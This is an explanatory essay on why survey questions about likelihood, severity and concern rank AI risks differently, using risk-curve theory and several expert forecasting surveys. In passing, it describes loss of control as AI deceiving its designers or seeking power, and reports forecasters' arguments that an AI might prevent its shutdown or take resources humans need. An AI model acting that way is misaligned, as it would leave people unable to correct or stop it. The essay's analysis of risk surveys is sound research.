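# Why likelihood questions and severity questions produce different rankings of AI risks

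## Three questions about a risk and the rankings they give

Researchers often survey experts to learn which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. They may ask how likely each risk is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, or which risks get too little money and work for their size. These questions can produce quite different rankings. An expert might rank AI-assisted fraud near the top by likelihood and near the bottom by severity, and do the reverse for an engineered pandemic, without changing any beliefs. Anyone who uses such a ranking to set priorities needs to know which question produced it, and how much of the difference between two rankings comes from the questions rather than from mistakes by the experts.

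### The risks that experts rank

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries questions of this sort. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ones. They asked about 24 risks from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 documented risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

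Several of the 24 risks are forms of misuse, in which people use AI to write malware, design weapons, run scams or flood a country with propaganda. False information is a separate entry that covers only systems that mislead people without anyone intending it. Loss of control is listed as AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users, possibly by deceiving them or seeking power. Concentration of power means that whoever owns the most capable systems accumulates wealth and influence. The other risks include discrimination, loss of privacy, worse jobs and the energy use of data centres.

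These entries are of different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several senses of "risk", including an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking), the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event is. A cyberattack is an unwanted event, while "competitive dynamics", in which developers and states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result, is a cause of such events. Entries also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so one imagined disaster can raise both entries in the ranking.

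### A risk as a spread of possible harms

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) supplied the standard definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, and none of the questions compared here fully covers it. They argued that an analyst has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each scenario s then has a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, {(s, p, x)}.

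The triplets can also form a curve that shows, for any amount of damage x, the probability of harm at least that large. Its height at x is the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios that cause damage of x or more, so the curve never rises as x increases. It starts at the probability of any damage at all and ends at the largest damage possible. Kaplan and Garrick also allowed for a category of scenarios that nobody has thought of, with its own probability, which matters for a technology whose failures have few precedents.

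Every such curve needs a fixed period. Engineers usually state probability per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* does, while Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years from 2025 to 2030. A steady 2% chance per year comes to roughly 10% over five years and 87% over a century, so a five-year estimate for one risk and a hundred-year estimate for another cannot go into the same ranking.

Damage also needs a unit, which is hard to choose for AI because its risks can cause several kinds of damage. For such risks, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the curve with a surface, with one axis for each kind. That keeps the information but gives no ranking, because someone still has to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of an elected government. Saeri and colleagues decided this in advance by defining five levels of severity across ten areas of harm. Their scale counts more than a million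 deaths, losses above $100 billion and "global democratic collapse" all as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues concede that the equivalences are rough, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

### What each question picks out

The answer to a likelihood question is the height of the curve at one point, which is the probability that the risk causes harm at or above some level, called the harm threshold. The threshold may be explicit, such as 50 deaths or one million deaths, or respondents may have to guess it. For example, "How likely is AI to mislead people?" implies a threshold of almost no harm, so the sensible answer is close to certainty. In the Delphi study, each expert spread 100 points over the five harm levels, so nobody had to guess a threshold. The levels for physical harm are: minor injuries at most, serious injuries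 without deaths, 1 to 99 casualties, up to a million deaths, and more than a million deaths. Adding the points from the most severe level down gives the expert's probability for each threshold.

Severity questions are harder to pin down, because "how bad would it be?" has at least three readings.

The respondent may think of the worst case. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* distinguishes the worst physically possible accident, however unlikely, from the worst accident a reasonable person would find believable. The difference is large for AI. If even very improbable paths count, an expert can trace one from many of the 24 risks to the same global disaster, so those risks tie in a ranking by worst possible case. Ranking by worst believable case avoids the ties but reintroduces a judgement of likelihood.

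A second respondent may think of the typical harm if the event happens. This is conditional severity, which leaves out how likely the event is. The answer depends on how the event is defined. The typical damage from a cyberattack using AI is modest, but the damage from one that blacks out several cities is much greater.

The third reading is expected harm, the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. For a risk with a single scenario, this is probability times damage, measured in deaths (or euros) per period. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk this way, since it treats a rare disaster and a frequent small accident as equal whenever their products match. In their view, the risk is the whole curve, and the expected value is only its mean.

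People do shift between these readings. In *Rating the Risks*, an early study of how experts and lay people judge technologies, experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to treat the two as the same thing, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. The researchers also asked how many times more deaths there would be in a disastrous year than in an average one. Based on their multipliers, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. Someone thinking of that year and someone thinking of the annual average can sincerely give opposite answers to "how risky is it?"

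Neglectedness is how little money, work or attention a risk receives relative to its size. The curve does not show this, so an expert who knew every probability and death toll would still need facts about budgets and staff to identify the most neglected risk. Where additional effort would do the most good also depends on tractability, which is how far a given increase in effort can reduce a risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability.

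### One set of beliefs, several orders

Take three invented risks over the same period. Each either happens, with a fixed number of deaths, or does not.

| Risk | Chance that it happens | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| B | 20% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

By likelihood the order is A, B, C. By conditional severity it is C, B, A, the exact reverse. By expected harm it is B, C, A. An expert who gave all three rankings in one afternoon would have contradicted nothing, since each follows from the same six numbers. (Neglectedness has no order here until someone says what is being spent on each risk.)

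Large harms are often rarer than small ones, and where that is true, ranking risks by likelihood roughly reverses their ranking by severity. The two rankings should therefore differ for risks like these, and a difference alone is not evidence of bias.

The likelihood order would stay the same even if the estimates had large errors, because 90%, 20% and 0.01% are far apart. The expected-harm order is less robust because it depends on the chance of C, which nobody can observe. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, C's expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, equal to B's, and any higher chance would put C first. Two careful experts who agree about everything else may well differ by a factor of ten on the chance of an event that has never happened.

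Each risk in the example has only one possible death toll, so its worst case and typical case are identical. Suppose A carried, besides its 90% chance of 100 deaths, a 0.1% chance of a million. Its typical harm would still be 100 deaths, so the order by typical harm would still be C, B, A. By worst case, A would now pass B, giving C, A, B. A's expected toll would rise from 90 to 1,090, just enough to pass C, and the order by expected harm would become B, A, C. Most real AI risks also carry a small chance of a much higher toll, so the full distribution of possible harm matters more than any single severity figure.

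A mean severity rating can also rank risks by likelihood. Saeri and colleagues report such a mean for each risk, on a scale of 1 to 5. On that scale, counting only deaths, 100 deaths and 50,000 deaths both fall in level 4, ten million in level 5, and no harm in level 1. The original A, B and C then average 3.7, 1.6 and barely more than 1, the same order as their likelihoods. Deaths rise by factors of hundreds or thousands from level to level while the rating rises by only one point, so a rare catastrophe hardly changes the mean. The mean is a fair summary of where experts put their points but a poor guide to expected deaths.

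Different questions can produce different rankings even when the probabilities aren't guesses. Slovic (1997), in *The Risk Game*, gives an example based on recorded deaths. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to use the first measure, and a union leader has reason to use the second. They could agree on every death and still disagree about whether mining had become riskier. Slovic concludes that a different definition of risk will probably put the available options in a different order, so whoever chooses the definition has power over the decision. In AI surveys, the people who write the question partly determine the ranking before any expert replies.

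### Arithmetic, wording and error

When two rankings of AI risks differ, then, there are three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The first is arithmetic, as with A, B and C. Researchers can check for it if they have collected each expert's whole spread of harms, because they can then compute the order each question should give and compare it with the order the expert gave. They can't do this if they have collected only separate "high, medium, low" ratings for likelihood and severity.

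A question's wording and format can also change a ranking even when beliefs stay the same. Besides the points exercise, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm" in the next five years. That wording doesn't specify the reason for concern, which could be that a harm is likely, that it is vast, or that nobody is dealing with it. The two rankings also come from partly different groups of people, because experts spread their points only for risks within their own expertise, with between 34 and 163 experts per risk, while everyone could choose a top three from the full list.

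Wording can change people's choices even when the quantity is the same. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 68% of surgery patients were alive after a year, and others read that 32% had died. Presenting the figures as deaths raised the share choosing radiation from 18% to 44%, and physicians were as susceptible as anyone else.

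Rankings can also differ because someone has judged badly, but disagreement alone does not show this. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of what a person knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who does not know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox would say it is safe to reach in, while people who know about the snake would not. His estimate is badly wrong, but his reasoning is not at fault. Two experts with different information can also rank AI risks differently without either of them reasoning badly. An answer is better evidence of error if it breaks the rules of the curve, such as by giving a higher probability to at least a million deaths than to at least fifty, or if it changes with something irrelevant to the danger. Saeri and colleagues suspect that one such irrelevant influence affected their own results, because experts may find it easier to picture a security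 disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social or economic decline, and this could distort the ratings of both.

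## How the size of harm asked about reorders risks

A likelihood question picks out one point on a risk's curve, so two risks can change places when the harm threshold moves. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published an early example that includes AI. At a conference in Oxford, participants gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight dangers would kill at least a million people before 2100, at least a billion, or everyone. The median answers were:

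| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

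Natural pandemics rank as the second most likely cause of a million deaths and AI as the second least likely, with natural pandemics rated six times as likely as AI. For a billion deaths, natural pandemics and AI tie. For extinction, AI ties for first place with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom), while natural pandemics are second from last and rated a hundred times less likely than AI.

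Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating these figures with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and including those zeros could have lowered the medians. The entries also differ in kind, since "all wars" adds up a century of deaths while "biggest natural pandemic" counts a single event. The fall in the pandemic row is easier to trust than the fall in the AI row, because several pandemics have killed more than a million people and none has come close to killing everyone.

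### Why the curves cross

Engineers call such a risk curve an exceedance curve, or an FN curve when the harm is deaths. According to TU Delft, the nuclear industry began using FN curves in the 1960s. Because the curve adds up separate scenarios, it starts as a staircase with one step for each. Kaplan and Garrick smooth it, since a scenario such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. Both axes can be logarithmic, so that a hundred deaths and a million deaths fit on the same chart.

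Whether two curves cross depends on how fast each one falls. For a low threshold x and a higher threshold y:

P(harm of at least y) = P(harm of at least x) × P(harm of at least y, given at least x)

The last term is the chance that a disaster that has reached x goes on to reach y. Suppose one risk is r times as likely as a second risk to reach x. The second is still more likely to reach y if its chance of escalating from x to y is more than r times that of the first.

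In the 2008 survey, the median estimates made natural pandemics six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI a hundred times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each risk's extinction estimate by its million-death estimate gives the chance that a disaster of that size escalates to extinction, which is one in two for AI and one in 1,200 for natural pandemics. AI's chance of escalating is 600 times as high, which more than offsets the sixfold difference in the likelihood of a million deaths. These ratios are rough, because the respondent who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. For example, the same division gives a 100% chance that an AI disaster that kills a billion people causes extinction, which few respondents can have believed.

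Some pairs of risks keep the same order whatever size of harm the question specifies. Wars in general are at least as likely as nuclear wars at every threshold, because they include nuclear wars. In the survey, nanotech weapons also rank above nanotech accidents in all three columns. For pairs like these, a vague question about likelihood doesn't change the order, though it still leaves the size of the gap unclear.

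### Nuclear war and AI in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put similar questions to a more carefully organised group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. They earned rewards for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons.

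The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
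| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

Nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. Natural pathogens drop from third place to last, behind both engineered pathogens and asteroids. (The pathogen figures come from a follow-up survey that most of the participants answered.)

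The forecasters' written arguments help explain why the nuclear curve falls so steeply. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live in places nobody would target, such as remote Pacific islands. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, and some doubted that even a global nuclear war would produce it. Some forecasters applied the point about remote populations to AI. Others argued that an AI system might prevent people from shutting it down, or use up resources that humans need to survive, in which case the harm might not stop at a partial catastrophe.

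The ranking also depends on the time period. In the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2050, as in those for 2100, the order of nuclear weapons and AI reverses between catastrophe and extinction. For 2030, they rated nuclear weapons as the likelier cause of both catastrophe (0.5% against 0.01%) and extinction (0.001% against 0.0001%). Nuclear weapons already exist, while much of the argument over AI was about whether sufficiently advanced systems would be developed in time.

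The tournament also asked about a much lower threshold for nuclear weapons, the use of one that kills more than 1,000 people in a single event. The superforecasters gave this a 4% chance by 2030. They thought nuclear weapons were one-eighth as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by that date, and 500 times less likely again to cause extinction. They also gave a 4% chance to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, so "they give nuclear weapons a 4% chance" is ambiguous unless the number of deaths and the date are stated.

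The specialists' figures show no reversal, with AI ranked above nuclear weapons for both catastrophe and extinction. Experts on nuclear weapons gave 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.55% for extinction, while experts on AI gave 12% and 3% for AI. But these estimates come from different groups, and the institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks too. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which group is more pessimistic in general.

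The superforecasters and the specialists agree that the AI curve is flatter than the nuclear one. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons among superforecasters, and 25% and 7% among specialists. The two groups disagree mainly about how high the AI curve starts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. Short-term accuracy doesn't show which group is right, since both did about equally well on the 38 questions that *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers.

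### Small and large AI disasters in 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same panel new questions about AI every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, and LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the American public. LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used two very different thresholds for harm from AI.

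The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave such an event, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

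The higher threshold was the tournament's catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel answered under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chances of a catastrophe caused by AI were:

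| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel considered a serious AI disaster by 2050 more likely than not, but an AI catastrophe by then unlikely even under rapid progress. An article could cite this survey to report either that experts expect AI to cause a disaster or that they think it probably won't. The exact ratio between the two probabilities is uncertain because the 62% estimate for a disaster did not assume either pace of progress.

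The threshold also changes the ranking of causes. For the 50-death event, forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by a group that included transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A transport accident can easily kill 50 people but can't kill 800 million, so it isn't a possible cause at the higher threshold. Deliberate weaponisation still is, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe or extinction. A government that planned only around the likeliest causes of a 50-death event could therefore give too little attention to the causes of the largest events.

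Wave 9 also compared AI with everything else that might kill a tenth of humanity. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress, more than all other causes combined, but roughly 30% with slow progress, even though the threshold was the same.

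That share depends on how people assign causes, so two people who expect the same AI-assisted pandemic might classify it differently. The question concerned catastrophes that AI directly causes, but some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right.

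### Thresholds joined by "or"

Wave 9's lower threshold combines deaths and money, and an event needs to reach only one of them. If X is the number of deaths and Y the financial damage, the probability of passing such a threshold is

P(X ≥ x or Y ≥ y) = P(X ≥ x) + P(Y ≥ y) − P(X ≥ x and Y ≥ y)

Kaplan and Garrick's risk surface gives the last term, the chance that both amounts are reached. Their example is a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, for which they tabulate the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. A threshold that either amount can meet is easier to pass, and it raises the ranking of risks that can do great damage of only one kind.

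Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of costing $100 billion without killing anyone, and a separate 1% chance of killing a million people at no financial cost. A second risk has a 5% chance of killing a million people. If the threshold for harm is a million deaths, the second risk is five times as likely to reach it. If the threshold is either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the first risk is more likely to reach it, at 11% compared with 5%.

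Surveys, laws and companies use very different pairs of numbers for deaths and financial damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of catastrophic risk in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the AI company OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". The last column below divides the financial damage by the deaths to show how much damage is equivalent to one death under each definition.

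| Definition | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" in the 2026 Delphi study | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| "Catastrophic risk" in the state laws | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| "Severe harm" at OpenAI | Thousands, including injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
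| Major harm event in Wave 9 | At least 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The Delphi study and Wave 9 set the same threshold for money, but the Delphi study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. One crashed airliner could be enough for Wave 9, so deaths are the easier way to qualify there. Money is probably the easier way in the Delphi study, where two million workers each losing just over $50,000 in wages would be enough, without any deaths. This helps explain why the study's experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave at most 1% to an AI catastrophe by the same year. The Delphi threshold also includes the collapse of democracy, which need not kill anyone.

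Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. They also say that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. A risk at 11% and another at 9% are too close for only the first to count as catastrophic.

Questions about harm also differ in whether they let losses be added together. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while estimates of cybercrime usually give a yearly total. As their baseline without AI, they cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a survey let respondents add up all such losses, cybercrime would pass a $100 billion threshold before AI made it any worse, although a single cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage would be extraordinary.

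A definition of "catastrophic" can also count people who are harmed but survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population and still allow eventual recovery. The tournament and Wave 9 use the same 10% threshold but count only deaths. A failure that left 800 million people without electricity for a month might meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

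### Comparing one survey with another

These surveys don't show a clear trend in concern about AI, because the direction depends on which 2022 group is compared with the 2008 respondents. In 2008, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100. In 2022, the AI experts gave it a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, more than double the 2008 figure, while the superforecasters gave 2.13%, less than half of it.

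Neither conclusion is reliable, because the questions and the respondents both differed. The 2008 threshold of a billion deaths was about 15% of humanity at the time, which was higher than the 2022 threshold. Only the 2022 question required the deaths to fall within five years. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and that movement gives unusual attention to extinction risks.

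The 2022 tournament and Wave 9 are easier to compare because both cover the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, but the Wave 9 forecasts of 2% and 10% were conditional on a particular pace of progress, while the AI experts' 12% forecast in 2022 was not. Such assumptions make a large difference. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070.

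The answer format may matter most at the highest thresholds, where probabilities are tiny. In a survey of the public for the tournament, asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this. If a percentage format discourages very small answers, it makes the curve look too flat and extinction too likely. The public's forecasts for nuclear weapons fit that pattern, with 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for extinction. The superforecasters' figure for extinction was more than fifty times smaller than their figure for catastrophe.

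LEAP also did not ask how likely other dangers, such as a pandemic or a conventional war, are to kill 50 people by 2050, so Wave 9's 62% cannot be used to rank AI against them at that threshold. Pandemics and conventional wars are both close to certain to kill that many people by then.

Median forecasts don't show how many experts rank risks differently at different thresholds. In LEAP's earlier waves, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. When experts disagree that much, the median curves for two risks can cross even if many experts put the same risk first at every threshold. To count those who change their ranking, researchers have to compare each person's answers to several questions.

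## Surveys that put several questions to the same experts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues allows at least part of this comparison, and its rankings by severity and by concern differ. The World Economic Forum and the research group AI Impacts have also put several questions to the same respondents.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team could track 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. They acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are.

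The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, participants received the experts' written comments and charts of the answers. Each expert's earlier answers were already filled in, so keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. In all, 214 people completed every round.

For each risk, experts spread their 100 points to answer the question "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" by 2030, assuming that governments and companies introduced no new safeguards against AI risks. They answered again assuming cost-effective safeguards. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several types of harm, they should use the highest level that any of them reached. A data breach that cost $50,000 but exposed two million people would therefore count as severe because of the loss of privacy.

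The study's severity ranking therefore comes from a likelihood question asked at five levels of harm. To turn the answers into a score, the researchers multiplied each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and added the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic, which scores 2.55. Adding up four points on the risk's curve gives the same number:

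mean severity = 1 + P(at least minor) + P(at least substantial) + P(at least severe) + P(catastrophic)

In the example, the score is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05. All four thresholds have equal weight, so moving ten percentage points from severe to catastrophic raises the score as much as moving ten from negligible to minor.

### The highest risks by severity

These five risks had the highest mean severity without new safeguards:

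| Risk | Experts in this field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

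The first and fifth means differ by only 0.05 points, partly because averages on a five-point scale tend to be close together. The estimated chances of catastrophe are further apart and produce a different ranking, in which competitive dynamics drops below both weapons and power centralisation.

False information would not be in the top five if the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe. Experts put that chance at roughly 17% for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and about 14% for governance failure, in which regulation fails to keep up with AI. Both figures exceed the 12.8% for false information, yet neither risk made the top five by mean severity. The ranking therefore depends on how the researchers summarise the same answers.

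False information has a high mean because experts thought it likely to do harm below the catastrophic level. Subtracting 1 and the chance of catastrophe from each mean leaves the sum of the other three probabilities in the formula. Those three average about 77% for false information and competitive dynamics, and 76% for the other three risks in the table. The one-point difference means little by itself, but it enters the mean three times, which offsets part of the nine-point gap in the chance of catastrophe between false information and dangerous capabilities.

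*Severity × Likelihood* also ranks risks by the probability of at least substantial harm, which starts at one death or a loss of $1 million. The published means imply that this probability is at least 63% for all five risks in the table. The threshold is too low for this ranking to show which of the five could cause a catastrophe.

### The experts' top concerns

For the question about top concerns, experts selected up to three risks without ranking them, because people testing the survey had found it artificial to rank risks beyond the first few. The most common choices were:

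| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

("Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.)

No risk came close to a majority. An even split of the experts' choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, and the top risk received only about twice an equal share. About a dozen more experts chose the top risk than chose the fifth.

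Three risks rank in the top five by both severity and concern: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five by severity, but two other risks involving misinformation replace them in the ranking by concern. Overreliance on AI moves much further, from 20th by severity to 8th by concern.

Some of these differences could arise even if every expert would rank the risks in the same order for both questions. A risk that everyone considers the fourth worst can have a very high average severity rating but get no votes when people choose only three.

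How the list divides risks also matters more when people can choose only a limited number. Misinformation takes up three entries: false information spread by accident, deliberate disinformation, and the loss of consensus reality. If the researchers had merged the last two, the combined entry would have received between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts' votes, depending on how many people chose both. It would have ranked first, above weapons, if about 5% of the panel had chosen loss of consensus reality without also choosing disinformation. But weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, and merging those two could have put their combined entry first instead.

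### Why overreliance moved twelve places

Only the 111 experts on overreliance rated its severity, but the other 161 members of the panel could also choose it as a concern. If those 161 worried about overreliance more than the specialists did, it could rank higher by concern than by severity even if everyone answered consistently. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this by comparing the specialists' severity ratings with their own top concerns.

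Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Risks outside an expert's field may be especially prominent in their mind, an effect related to the availability heuristic. Experts may also care about harms that the severity scale does not fully cover.

The second explanation fits overreliance well. The study defines it as trusting or depending on AI in ways that may lead to emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI systems and weaker social ties. The scale's ten areas of harm include death, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy, but none covers loneliness or emotional dependence. An expert who worries that millions of people will replace friends with chatbots can choose overreliance as a top concern, but has no obvious place on the scale to record that harm.

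The ratings for AI welfare (how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient) show that a missing category can distort a score. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the one for human rights. Several experts wrote that their ratings mainly reflected uncertainty about how to do this. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

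Competitive dynamics probably moved in the opposite direction for a different reason. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An expert rating its severity can include every disaster that a race between AI companies might lead to, but may prefer to name the disasters themselves when choosing three risks that will cause harm.

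The experts' written comments show that they also had different reasons for concern. One chose unequal performance across groups, loss of consensus reality and cyberattacks because "they're already materialising and set to worsen". Another chose privacy and security because failures there make many other harms possible. Both reasons differ from expecting a risk to reach a high level of harm by 2030.

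### How much the severity ranking can bear

The 95% intervals in the severity table show how much the estimated chance of catastrophe might change with a different sample of experts. To calculate them, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the experts' answers. All five intervals include 17.5%, so the study gives weak grounds for putting these risks in a strict order. (Overlapping intervals do not prove that two risks are equal, especially when some experts rated both.)

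The averages are least stable for risks with few raters. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, compared with 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. If one of the 34 moved all 100 points from negligible to catastrophic, the average chance of catastrophe from environmental harm would rise by almost three percentage points. For transparency, the same change would add about 0.6 points. A three-point shift matters because environmental harm averages 12% with safeguards, and Saeri and colleagues list it among the risks that stay above a 10% chance of catastrophe even then.

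Average scores also hide disagreement, and may reflect a view that few of the experts hold. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over how many points to give catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with few precedents, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. In the sample comments participants saw about AI pursuing its own goals, some experts thought this could quickly become catastrophic, while others doubted that current systems could have goals at all.

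Experts also seem to have measured harm in different ways. One, commenting on false information, wrote that the global cost of scams was "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The scale's financial threshold for catastrophe was $100 billion, which equals $20 billion a year for five years, so this expert was apparently adding up five years of losses.

Most of the others probably weren't. The averages imply at least a 22% chance that harm from false information stays below the severe level, which starts at $100 million in losses. That would be hard to believe if everyone had added up losses around the world for five years. Some experts may instead have been thinking of a single incident, or only of the extra damage due to AI.

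The question did not specify whether to count only that extra damage. One participant gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and may die waiting. A more accurate blood test exists, but these patients might not be able to afford it. The participant asked whether to count all the deaths or only the additional deaths compared with whatever method doctors would have used instead.

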